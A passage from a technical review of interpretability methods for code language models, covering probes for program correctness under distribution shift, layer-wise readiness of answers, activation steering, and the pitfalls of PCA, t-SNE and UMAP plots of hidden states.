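In the four-way test, all candidates answer the same task, so a probe gains nothing by recognising difficult tasks. Many other studies pool programs from different tasks, which lets a probe do well by giving low scores to all programs for hard tasks. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*

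The researchers had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten programs per problem and judge their own programs, answering only Yes or No. The verdicts were mediocre, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and wrong programs) between 57% and 74%. The researchers trained predictors on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, and vice versa. To test a change of programming language, they used 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, and kept each problem in the same split in all three languages. They repeated everything on three partitions of the problems.

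The table shows AUROC for predicting whether a program is correct. Confidence is the probability of Yes, and the value probe is a linear probe restricted to six dimensions, explained below.

| Model and predictor | LiveCodeBench | Moved to BigCodeBench | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder: confidence | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder: linear probe | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
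| Qwen3-Coder: PCA direction | 0.844 | 0.580 | 0.807 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-Coder: value probe | 0.838 | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss: confidence | 0.723 | 0.648 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss: linear probe | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss: PCA direction | 0.767 | 0.618 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| gpt-oss: value probe | 0.803 | 0.638 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

The linear probe clearly outperforms confidence in the language it was trained on, but loses most or all of that lead in a new one. Confidence hardly changes, since it needs no training on labelled programs. The drop from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench overstates how poorly the probe transfers, because BigCodeBench is harder for every method. Even a probe trained on BigCodeBench scores only 0.688 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.649 for gpt-oss.

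The scores are much lower when the comparison includes only programs for the same problem. After a change of language, every method's AUROC is between 0.58 and 0.64 within problems, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when problems are pooled. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the last token of the problem, before any code exists, reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.891, slightly above the 0.886 of a probe on the judging prompt, which includes the program. Within problems, the first probe is at chance (0.514), as expected, because all ten programs follow the same prompt. These results strengthen the suspicion that Di Cicco's probe mainly detected hard problems.

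Hidden states carry some information about the individual program. A probe on the last token of code written by gpt-oss scored 0.781 when comparing answers to the same problem, but this fell to 0.623 in a new language. Probes like these therefore work better for deciding which problems need testing than for choosing the best of several answers.

Campos and colleagues also predicted whether the model's own verdict was right. For this they used distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace of the hidden state that controls the verdict. Suppose that the model says No to program A and Yes to program B. The method replaces the part of A's hidden state that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of B's:

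h′ = h(A) + R Rᵀ (h(B) − h(A))

The six columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Training adjusts R until the model gives B's verdict when judging A. The value probe then takes only these six dimensions as input.

On Qwen3-Coder, the ordinary probe's AUROC for verdicts fell from 0.761 to 0.668 in a new language, while the value probe's fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. Random six-dimensional subspaces scored 0.48 to 0.61, so having few dimensions doesn't explain the advantage. The value probe had no significant advantage on gpt-oss, and none of the verdict predictors transferred reliably between benchmarks. Part of a hidden state can control an answer without indicating whether the answer is right. At some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but the value probe predicted whether the verdict was right no better than a probe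 on random dimensions.

### When an answer is available and when it is ready

A probe can also read information that no later layer uses, such as what *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls "leftover" information from earlier processing.

Chen and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between information a probe can read and information the model's own layers can use. Their target is the one-digit result of a short program, which is simpler to define than correctness. One program sets `a` to 3 and `b` to 4, repeats `a, b = b, a + 1` four times and returns `a`, which is then 5. The prompt ends with a comment, `# The value of result is "`, so the next token should be the digit.

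The answer is *available* from the first layer at which a linear probe on the last token's hidden state predicts the right digit. To test whether it is *ready*, the researchers run the model a second time on the comment alone, without the program. After layer l, they replace the last token's hidden state with the one from the full prompt and let the remaining layers finish. The comment alone makes the model favour the digit 1, so they subtract that preference:

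corrected logits = logits with the transferred state − logits without it

The answer is ready at the first layer where both this test and the probe give the right digit. Vocabulary lenses, such as the logit lens, skip the remaining layers instead of running them.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gap between availability and readiness averages 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, it ranges from 24% to 42%. The gap can't be negative, because readiness is defined to require that the probe be right too, so finding a gap proves little by itself. Comparing the two methods independently is a better test. In 74.2% of programs, the probe was right at the same layer as the transfer test or an earlier one.

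Using the first layer where the probe is correct also makes the answer seem available earlier than it is, because a probe with ten possible digits is sometimes right by chance. But the mean gap stayed around ten layers when Chen and colleagues required correct predictions at two or three layers in a row.

The two measures help locate failures. When a program needed four arithmetic steps instead of two, the share of cases in which the answer became ready but the final output was wrong rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. Increasing the depth of function calls from one to three caused a different problem, cutting the share of programs whose answer ever became ready from about 79% to 40%, although a probe could still find the answer at a similar depth in the model.

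### Moving and restoring hidden states

Chen and colleagues then intervened on the hidden states to test whether these categories predict the model's behaviour. They first moved states into another short prompt and let the model produce any token, not just a digit. The model gave the right answer 3% to 18% of the time with states from before the readiness layer, depending on the type of program and the layer, and 20% to 44% of the time with states from the readiness layer.

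For programs where the answer was ready at an earlier layer but the model's final output was wrong, the researchers blended the earlier state into a later layer, using 30% of the earlier state and 70% of the current one. This corrected an average of 47.8% of the wrong answers. The same blend also made some correct answers wrong. In the arithmetic programs, 60% of the originally correct answers stayed correct, compared with 96% in programs that only passed a value along.

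A similar blend corrected the answers for 22% to 38% of programs whose answer had been available but never clearly ready. Between 84% and 100% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. The experiment did not include a comparison with states from unrelated programs, which would have shown how often a disturbance produces the right digit by chance.

The component study did include that comparison, using its matched pairs of looped and written-out programs. In 70 cases where the model got the written-out version wrong, the researchers copied the feed-forward output of the second-to-last layer from the loop version into the run on the written-out version. This closed 59.8% of the gap between the two versions in the right answer's logit, while the output from an unrelated program closed 29.5%. Copying the outputs of two neighbouring layers closed 82.6% and corrected 13 of the 70 answers.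 This is fairly good evidence that these components contribute to the difference, though only in one model and one type of program.

Two checks support the transfer method. In the first, the researchers kept the original prompt and blocked attention from the question to the code after each layer, so they didn't have to transfer any hidden states. Accuracy by layer had a correlation of 0.978 with the transfer results. In the second, they used three other target prompts, which gave an average correlation of 0.971. These correlations compare average curves, and curves that rise with depth can correlate strongly even if the methods give different results for individual programs.

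Both the transfer test and the attention block prevent later layers from using information from the code, which they can normally access. A hidden state may therefore fail the test even though the model uses it together with information from other tokens. The model still gave the correct answer for 17.7% of the 8,255 programs whose answer never became ready, compared with 10% for guessing a digit.

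A successful transfer can also mislead because, as Campos and colleagues point out, a transplanted state can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The result also depends on how the state is inserted. Completely replacing the later state corrected only 10.4% of the programs whose ready answer came out wrong, far fewer than blending did.

### What would show that a model uses a correctness direction

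For a correctness direction, causal evidence needs more than a change in output. Pushing hidden states towards "correct" should make the model write more programs that pass, and pushing them the other way should make it write fewer. Removing the direction should also lower the pass rate. Random directions of the same size should do much less. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives formulas for both interventions, which in simplified form are

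push: h′ = h + α d
remove: h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

where d is a direction of length 1, α is the strength of the push and μ is the average hidden state. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites two further requirements from earlier work, that an intervention should affect the target property completely and leave unrelated information alone. An intervention on correctness shouldn't, for example, stop the model from writing valid syntax.

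In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) steered DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion model that fills in masked parts of a program over several steps. They used the difference between the mean hidden states of programs that passed and programs that failed as the steering direction. The model solved 43.3% of the problems without steering and an average of 42.9% when steered in random directions. Steering towards "pass" lowered the share solved to 38.8%, and steering towards "fail" lowered it to 29.8%.

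The larger drop suggests that the direction affects the model's computation in some way, but the positive push failed, which is evidence that the direction does not simply control correctness. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a single verdict is too coarse to repair code, because one program may need a different loop boundary and another a different algorithm. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction in small evaluations, and these also changed the outputs, but not as intended.

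Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, split the hidden states of Gemma-2-2b, a small general model, into thousands of features and selected one that was active more often for correct programs. Adding its direction to the hidden states fixed 4.04% of wrong programs and broke 14.66% of correct ones. Removing it had a stronger effect, breaking 83.6% of correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature.

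Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code. This is more accurate than calling it necessary for correctness, because after they removed the direction, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. The features that best predicted correctness were also different from the ones they selected for steering.

A probe can point to the wrong place to intervene. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) ranked attention heads in two models by how well probes could detect security vulnerabilities from them, and again by how much switching each head off changed the model's preference for safe code. The two rankings had few top heads in common. Intervening on the top heads from the second ranking, with separate directions for safety and correctness, worked better than prompting, fine-tuning or steering with a single direction.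 The study measured the gain in correctness using GPT-4.1's judgements, which agreed well with a human's, and not by running tests.

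## Plotting hidden states with PCA and other linear projections

The probes and correctness directions in the previous sections all started from labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses none, so it can reveal structure that nobody thought to label. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) say that the main scientific use of such plots is to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. However, in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) looked at publications outside computer science and found that researchers often used plots to confirm what they already expected, and that misreadings were common.

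### How PCA works

Suppose that a researcher has saved n hidden states from one layer, each with d entries. PCA then takes five steps.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average hidden state from each one: x = h − mean(h).
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ x xᵀ, which has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells record how pairs of entries vary together.
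3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which C v = λ v, and sort them by λ, largest first.
4. Project each centred hidden state onto the first two eigenvectors. The dot products x · v₁ and x · v₂ are its coordinates in the plot.
5. Report the explained variance of each component, λₖ divided by the sum of all the λs.

PCA uses the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C because the variance of the points along a unit vector v is vᵀ C v. This variance is largest when v is the first eigenvector, where it equals the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the earlier ones.

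For example, the four two-dimensional hidden states (12, 6), (11, 7), (9, 3) and (8, 4) have mean (10, 5), so the centred points are (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Both entries have variance 2.5, and their covariance is 2. The first eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2 with λ = 4.5, and the second is (1, −1)/√2 with λ = 0.5. The first component therefore explains 90% of the variance. The first two points have coordinate 2.12 along it, and the last two have −2.12.

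For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the covariance matrix C would have 12.8 million entries. Software usually gets the same components without building C, by using a singular value decomposition of the centred data. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so plots from two runs may be mirror images of each other.

A PCA projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, which is not true of t-SNE or UMAP. Two points far apart in the plot are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, though points that overlap may still be far apart along a direction the plot leaves out. Distances in the plot can only be read this way if both axes use the same scale, and many plotting tools stretch the second component to fill the frame.

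### What preprocessing does to the picture

Skipping centring changes the components themselves. In the four-point example, the first component then lies within one degree of the direction from the origin to the mean and accounts for 99.3% of the total squared length, which mostly reflects how far the points are from the origin. Ning and colleagues left out centring on purpose, to keep the origin in its place in the plot. This is reasonable when the direction from the origin matters, but the resulting percentages aren't comparable with those of ordinary PCA.

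Dividing every hidden state by its own length leaves only differences in direction. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, so without this step the last few layers would account for most of the variance in a plot of all layers. However, two vectors that differ only in length become the same point. The division should come before centring, because dividing afterwards pushes points near the average out to the same distance from it as the extreme ones.

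Dividing each entry by its standard deviation stops a few large entries from setting the axes. But it also gives entries that hardly vary the same weight as the rest, which amplifies any noise in them. The plot then depends on the individual coordinates, which have no fixed meaning. Rotating the whole space before scaling would change the plot, whereas an ordinary PCA plot would stay the same.

Dropping the first token keeps its very long vector from dominating the first principal component. Removing other outliers by eye is riskier, because they may be the very structure the plot should reveal. It is better to set a rule in advance, such as a maximum vector length relative to the median, and to report how many points it removed.

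### A label that the plot leaves out

Suppose hidden states vary along only three perpendicular directions. The first encodes program length, the second encodes formatting, and the third encodes a label with two equally common values. Along the third direction, the examples for each label value have a mean of +3 or −3, with noise of variance 1 around each mean, so the total variance is 3² + 1 = 10.

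| Direction | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 | 62.5% |
| Formatting | 50 | 31.25% |
| Label | 10 | 6.25% |

Although the first two components hold 93.75% of the variance, plotting them shows one oval cloud with the two colours thoroughly mixed. A linear probe that splits the data at zero along the third direction is 99.9% accurate, because it is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations on the wrong side.

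Plotting the third component would reveal the label, so it helps to plot more than two. If the researcher knows the length of each program, regressing it out also works. This removes the variance of 100, so the label becomes the second component and the cloud splits into two bands. Scaling each entry to unit variance is less dependable. If the three directions matched three entries, scaling would give them all variance 1, and PCA could no longer rank them. In a real model each direction usually spreads over many entries, so scaling may not change the order much.

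PCA can also discard the label when it is used to preprocess a probe's input. In this example, Di Cicco's rule of keeping 95% of the variance would retain the label, because the first two components explain slightly less than 95%. If the two nuisance variances were 200 and 100, those components would explain 96.8%, and PCA would remove the label before the data reached the probe.

PCA depends only on the data's mean and covariance, and very different datasets can share both. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this with a plain Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians and the outline of a dinosaur, which all have the same principal components.

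### One basis per layer or one for all

When plotting many layers, researchers must choose which hidden states to fit PCA on. Fitting it separately at each layer gives the two-dimensional projection that preserves the most variance in that layer, but the axes of neighbouring plots are not directly comparable. A component can flip its sign from one layer to the next. Two components with similar variances can also swap order, which makes the point cloud seem to turn in an animation even though the hidden states have barely changed.

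The alternative is to pool the hidden states of all layers and fit one basis. A point's movement between layers in the plot then shows the part of its actual movement that lies in the plane. However, the pooled variance includes both differences between the layers' averages and differences between programs within a layer. If the averages differ greatly between layers, the first components show mostly depth. A researcher interested in differences between programs can subtract each layer's average before fitting.

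Even when each layer is centred and rescaled to the same size, a single basis fits some layers much better than others. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) prepared the 13 layers of Pythia-160M, a small text model, in this way and fitted 16 components to all of them together. Each vector was an average over all positions that come before a given token. The components kept 82.7% of the pooled variance, but they kept 79% in the middle of the network, 52% at the output and only 12% at layer 0. If the points of an early layer lie close together in such a plot, the shared axes may miss the directions in which that layer varies. Reporting the explained variance for each layer would show this.

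In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) fitted PCA to layer 0 alone and projected every later layer onto the same axes. They argue that these fixed axes make the plotted paths reflect actual distances. However, the plots show only distances along directions in which token embeddings vary, so they miss anything that later blocks write in other directions. The method also fails for studies that read the last token when every prompt ends in the same one, because layer 0 then has no variance to fit.

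Two experimental conditions need common axes for the same reason that layers do. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements and instructed it either to answer honestly or to lie. Within each condition, they took the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements. The two differences were roughly parallel in the layers where they first appeared, then perpendicular, and nearly opposite by the later layers. Fitting a separate PCA to each condition could have hidden this rotation or made one appear by accident. The researchers plotted both conditions in one basis and also measured the angle between the differences in the full hidden-state space, so the finding doesn't depend on the plot.

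### Layers and components in GPT-2 and LLaMA

Ning and colleagues provide the fullest set of PCA plots across layers. They studied two text models, GPT-2 and LLaMA, using passages from books published before 1919 as input (128 passages for GPT-2). The plots may look different for a code model given programs.

In one study, the layers lined up in order of depth when a single basis was fitted to the hidden states of all layers. The vectors had to be scaled to unit length, because otherwise the long vectors of the later layers hid everything else. GPT-2's plot also has a wavy pattern within each layer. This comes from the position embeddings that GPT-2 adds to its token embeddings, which form a kind of helix in the full space before projection. LLaMA encodes position inside attention instead, and its pattern is less clear.

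A second set of plots shows only what attention and the feed-forward networks add to the residual stream, in layers 3 to 9 of GPT-2 and 7 to 28 of LLaMA. The two kinds of output fell into separate regions. Here, scaling the vectors to unit length did not change the result, so a difference in length alone does not explain the separation.

Ning and colleagues fitted the PCA axes to individual hidden states but, to reduce clutter, plotted the average over all passages. Averaging 128 passages shrinks any independent variation between them by a factor of about 11, so two groups that overlap heavily could appear as separate regions. Their UMAP plots use individual vectors and also show the separation, so averaging is unlikely to explain it. Another possible explanation is that each component adds its own constant vector to every token, which would separate the groups whatever the text. Subtracting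 each component's average output in each layer and plotting again would test this.

### Arcs and horseshoes

The ordering of the layers is weaker evidence of structure than the separation of the components, because a path through the layers looks orderly in a PCA plot almost regardless of what the model does.

The mathematics comes from Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. They were studying plots of a network's weights during training, and asked what such a plot would look like if every step were random. A random walk adds an independent random vector at each step:

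x(t) = x(t−1) + ξ(t)

When the walk has many steps n, and the space has far more dimensions than that, they proved that

explained variance of component k = 6 / (π² k²)

position on component k at step t ∝ (1/k) cos(π k t / n)

The first principal component of a high-dimensional random walk holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%, even though the walk has no preferred direction. At step t of n, the first coordinate is proportional to c = cos(πt/n) and the second to cos(2πt/n) = 2c² − 1, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Plots of higher components give other smooth figures, known as Lissajous curves. Simulated walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formulas closely.

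Points close in time share most of their steps, so they are close in space. The squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, and in data like these the slowest changes account for the most variance.

The residual stream is a running sum of layer updates, like a random walk. If the 28 updates in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were equally long and mutually perpendicular, the first two principal components would hold 60.9% and 15.3% of the variance, almost exactly the values for an infinitely long random walk. A model whose layers push in unrelated directions should therefore trace an arc with about three quarters of its variance in the plane of the first two components.

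Published layer paths look like this. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) pooled the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, taking two per layer, and found a curved trajectory. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied pooled PCA to three Llama models and found smooth curves with the points in order of depth. They take this as a sign of structure in the residual stream, but a random walk would also produce such curves. Their comparison between models is more informative, since the paths being compared are all running sums. The third principal component of a model trained only on safety data had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the reference direction, compared with more than 0.98 for models trained on general data.

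Shuffling the order of the layers, a popular control, doesn't solve this problem. Fernando and Guitchounts plotted individual entries of the residual stream against their rate of change and counted 10.7 rotations on average, compared with about zero after shuffling. In such a plot, the value must rise while the rate is positive and fall while it is negative, so any value that fluctuates smoothly traces loops. Shuffling removes both the smoothness and any meaning the loops might have, so it can't show which of them produced the rotations. Pandey and colleagues' shuffled-layer control has the same weakness.

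A better control keeps the running sum and randomises only the directions. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) used this kind of control on the paths of an optimiser rather than on layers. It shuffled the step lengths of each path and gave each step a random direction. In the smaller models, the real paths needed slightly fewer components than the random ones to reach 99% of the variance (13.1 against 14.7 at 135 million parameters), so much of their apparent simplicity also appears in random paths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real paths needed more components than the random ones (82.8 against 51.3).

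For layers, it makes sense to keep the step lengths in their original order, because Fernando and Guitchounts found that steps grow towards the end of the model:

```
steps = H[1..L] - H[0..L-1]     # one path, averaged over programs
sizes = length of each step
repeat 1000 times:
    u    = one random unit vector per step
    path = running sum of sizes * u
    record the variance shares of its first two components
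```

If the real shares fall within the range of the random ones, the arc needs no further explanation.

The angle between successive steps, measured in the full space, is a more direct test, because in a random walk it is close to 90 degrees. Pandey and colleagues measured it in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, and their averages convert to 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning and analogy prompts and 15 to 18 degrees for small changes of wording. Successive layers in these models therefore move the hidden state in related directions, unlike the steps of a random walk. Part of the effect may come from averaging over tokens, which cancels whatever is specific to one token. According to Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, when a long walk has a consistent drift of this kind, the first component picks out the drift and the others behave like those of a plain random walk, so the bend in the second component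 may still be no more than a random walk would produce.

The projection can also introduce curvature. Quemy built an artificial version of Pythia's layers in which every step was an affine map (multiplication by a matrix, plus a constant) in all 768 dimensions, with some noise. In the 16-component projection, these steps looked nonlinear, and a curved model's advantage over a linear one was 88% as large as in the real data. Most of the apparent curvature came from the shape of the cloud of points.

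Programs within a single layer can also form an arc. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, applied multidimensional scaling to 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. This method places points to reproduce a table of distances, and its classical form is equivalent to PCA when those are straight-line distances. The members formed two horseshoes, one per party, and PCA on the raw votes gave a similar picture. They also proved that a horseshoe appears when points are ordered along a line but only short distances are accurate, because the measured distances level off as points get farther apart.

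Hidden states could easily meet that condition. Suppose that programs of 10 and 12 lines have similar vectors, but a 10-line program is about as far from a 100-line program as from a 200-line one. PCA will then tend to arrange the programs along a horseshoe, in order of length. The second axis doesn't represent a second property, and if the ends of the horseshoe curve towards each other, that doesn't mean the shortest and longest programs have anything special in common.

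Differences in timing can also produce extra components. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal, each with a slightly different delay. PCA returns several components for this single signal, and the later ones resemble the derivatives of the first. If a model computes the same fact at layer 14 for one program and layer 16 for another, PCA on the pooled layer paths could produce spurious components in the same way.

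### Axes chosen with labels

A researcher who already has labels can choose an axis that separates them. The simplest is the difference between the two classes' average hidden states, as for the correctness directions. The weight vector of a trained probe is another. Linear discriminant analysis divides by the variation within each class:

w = S⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the class averages and S is the covariance within classes. In the three-direction example above, suppose that programs with the first label also happen to be 3 units shorter on average. The difference of means is then (−3, 0, 6), with a good deal of length in it. Discriminant analysis divides the first entry by 100 and the last by 1, which gives (−0.03, 0, 6), and length all but vanishes. With fewer examples than dimensions S has no inverse, so the method needs a penalty or a PCA step first.

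These axes reveal the hidden label that PCA missed, but they will also separate points that were labelled at random. If we split 444 vectors of 2,560 random numbers, the size of Di Cicco's dataset, into two equal classes at random, the difference of means will separate the classes by about 2√(2560/444) = 4.8 standard deviations. When we plot the same points along this axis, about 99% lie on the correct side, in two convincing clouds. This happens because each point shifts its own class average slightly towards itself, and these shifts add up over 2,560 dimensions. New points drawn from the same noise would form a single cloud. The effect is usually smaller with real hidden states, but a reader can't judge its size from the plot.

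The axis should be computed from training examples and the plotted points should come from held-out ones, with the same precautions against data leakage as for a probe. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows how much separation arises by chance.

Discriminant analysis gives at most K − 1 axes for K classes. Eight variable types allow up to seven axes, but a pass-or-fail label allows only one, so a two-dimensional plot needs another. A sensible choice is the first principal component of the training vectors after the label direction has been removed from them. This component shows the largest source of remaining variation and is perpendicular to the label direction by construction.

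When all of a plot's axes are directions derived from labels, they may not be perpendicular in the model. Yang and colleagues followed single prompts through the layers along three such directions: true against false statements, honest against lying instructions, and successful against failed lies. The paths of their example prompts started close together and began to diverge around layer 9. A graph draws these directions at right angles regardless. If two of them had a cosine similarity of 0.8, every unit of movement along one would also appear as 0.8 units along the other, and a single change in the hidden state would look like two. Printing the cosine similarities between the axes beside the plot lets readers account for this overlap.

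## Plotting hidden states with t-SNE and UMAP

A PCA plot is a flat projection, so it can only show structure that lies in one plane. Two popular methods, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), drop this restriction. Both give every hidden state a point in the plot and move the points until near neighbours in the full space are also close together in the plot. This can separate many groups that differ in many directions, but longer distances in the plot lose most of their meaning.

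### How t-SNE places the points

The algorithm, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced, first turns distances into probabilities. For hidden states x_i and x_j,

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

where the sum runs over all points except i. This is the probability of choosing j as the neighbour of i if nearer points are more likely choices. Each point has its own width σ_i. The user sets one number for the whole dataset, the perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the σ_i that satisfies

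2^H(i) = perplexity, with H(i) = −Σ_j p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Perplexity is a smooth count of a point's neighbours. It equals 30 when the point's probability is spread evenly over 30 others.

Take a point with three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3. The table shows their probabilities for three widths.

| Neighbour | Distance | σ = 1 | σ = 1.156 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.806 | 0.727 | 0.487 |
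| B | 2 | 0.180 | 0.237 | 0.334 |
| C | 3 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.179 |
| Perplexity | | 1.72 | 2.00 | 2.79 |

If the user asks for a perplexity of 2, the search stops at σ = 1.156. If the distances were 10, 20 and 30 instead, it would stop at σ = 11.56 and return the same three probabilities. After this step, t-SNE no longer has any information about how tightly packed a region was.

The algorithm then averages the two conditional probabilities for each pair and divides by the number of points, n, giving p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / (2n). Each point's p_ij values therefore sum to more than 1/(2n), so even an outlier has some influence on the layout.

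In the plot, where the points have positions y_i, the similarity is

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs of different points. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this function because a plane has too little room to reproduce all the distances in a high-dimensional space. The function falls off slowly, which lets moderately distant points move much farther apart. Before normalisation, it drops to 0.01 at a distance of about 10, whereas the bell curve exp(−d²) reaches that value at about 2.1.

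Finally, t-SNE moves the points to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

C = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

Placing two true neighbours far apart costs a lot, because a large p_ij then meets a small q_ij. Placing two distant points side by side costs little. The minimisation uses gradient descent, with the gradient

∂C/∂y_i = 4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j) / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)

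Each step moves the points against this gradient, so a pair moves together if p_ij is larger than q_ij and apart if it is smaller. In the original experiments, the points started in a tiny random cloud and moved for 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p_ij by 4. This early exaggeration pulls neighbours into tight clumps, leaving room for whole clumps to move past one another. The default factor in scikit-learn is now 12.

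### How UMAP places the points

UMAP starts from a graph. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, connect each hidden state to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the setting `n_neighbors`, and give each connection the weight

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(x_i, x_j) − ρ_i) / σ_i)

Here d is the distance set by `metric`, and ρ_i is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always gets weight 1. The algorithm chooses σ_i so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. For the neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, ρ is 1, σ is 1.13, and the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17, which add up to log₂ 3 = 1.585. Multiplying all the distances by ten again leaves the weights unchanged.

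If the weights in the two directions are u and v, the combined weight is u + v − uv. This is the probability that at least one of two independent connections exists. For example, weights of 0.41 and 0.17 combine to 0.51.

In the plot, the similarity of two points at distance D is 1 / (1 + a D^(2b)). The software fits a and b to the setting `min_dist`, which controls how closely points can pack together. According to McInnes and colleagues, the layout should minimise the cross-entropy between the graph weights w and the plot similarities v:

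loss = −Σ [w log v + (1 − w) log(1 − v)]

The first term attracts connected points and the second repels unconnected ones. Since 10,000 points form about 50 million pairs, UMAP computes only a random sample of the repulsions:

```
for each epoch:
    for each connection (i, j) with weight w:
        with probability w:
            move y_i and y_j towards each other
            repeat 5 times:
                pick a random point s
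                move y_i away from y_s
    make the steps smaller
```

Raising UMAP's `n_neighbors` brings out larger structures and blurs small ones. A low value tends to break the graph into separate pieces, and McInnes and colleagues showed that it can also make sampling noise look like structure. They consider `min_dist` mainly an aesthetic setting.

### The loss that UMAP really minimises

Sampling the repulsions changes the result more than UMAP's developers intended. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out the average effect of the sampling and found that the weight of the repulsion between two points is not 1 − w but

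r = (s_i + s_j) m / 2n

where s_i is the sum of the weights at point i, usually close to log₂ k, and m is the number of random points per attraction. In a dataset of gene activity in worm cells, 1 − w averaged 0.9999, while r was never above 0.0043.

With so little repulsion, the loss is lowest when the similarity in the plot is w / (w + r). This is 0 for unconnected points and nearly 1 for connected ones, almost regardless of w. For 5,000 hidden states and the default settings (k = 15, m = 5), r is about 0.004, so even a weak connection (w = 0.17) has a target similarity of 0.98. UMAP therefore mostly reproduces *which* points are neighbours and ignores how near they are. Damrich and Hamprecht reversed the weights in the worm data so that each cell's farthest neighbour counted most, and the plot looked much the same and, in their view, slightly better.

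They also gave UMAP 1,000 points from a flat ring, which needed no reduction, and started the layout at the correct positions. After 10,000 epochs, the ring had shrunk almost to a thin line. A layout with all points extremely far apart would have had a lower loss under UMAP's published loss function than UMAP's result did (62,959 against 70,235), which confirms that UMAP minimises something else. Thin strands in a UMAP plot of hidden states are therefore weak evidence that the states vary along a line.

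Damrich and Hamprecht tentatively attribute UMAP's success to the balance between total attraction and total repulsion. Their result also means that choices determining the neighbour graph, such as scaling, distance metric and which points to include, matter more than UMAP's elaborate weighting.

### What each choice changes on hidden states

Euclidean distance depends on a hidden state's length as well as its direction. Suppose hidden states A and B point the same way with lengths 100 and 50, while C has length 50 and points 45 degrees away. B's nearest neighbour is C by Euclidean distance (38, against 50 for A), but A by cosine distance, which compares only directions. Direction is usually the better choice for Llama and Qwen models, because the normalisation before each component removes the length anyway. A simple way to compare directions is to scale every vector to length 1 and then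 use Euclidean distance, which gives the same neighbours as cosine distance for unit vectors. De Bodt and colleagues did this with language-model vectors of 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs. Setting `metric="cosine"` after PCA does not have the same effect, because PCA moves the origin and so changes the angles between vectors.

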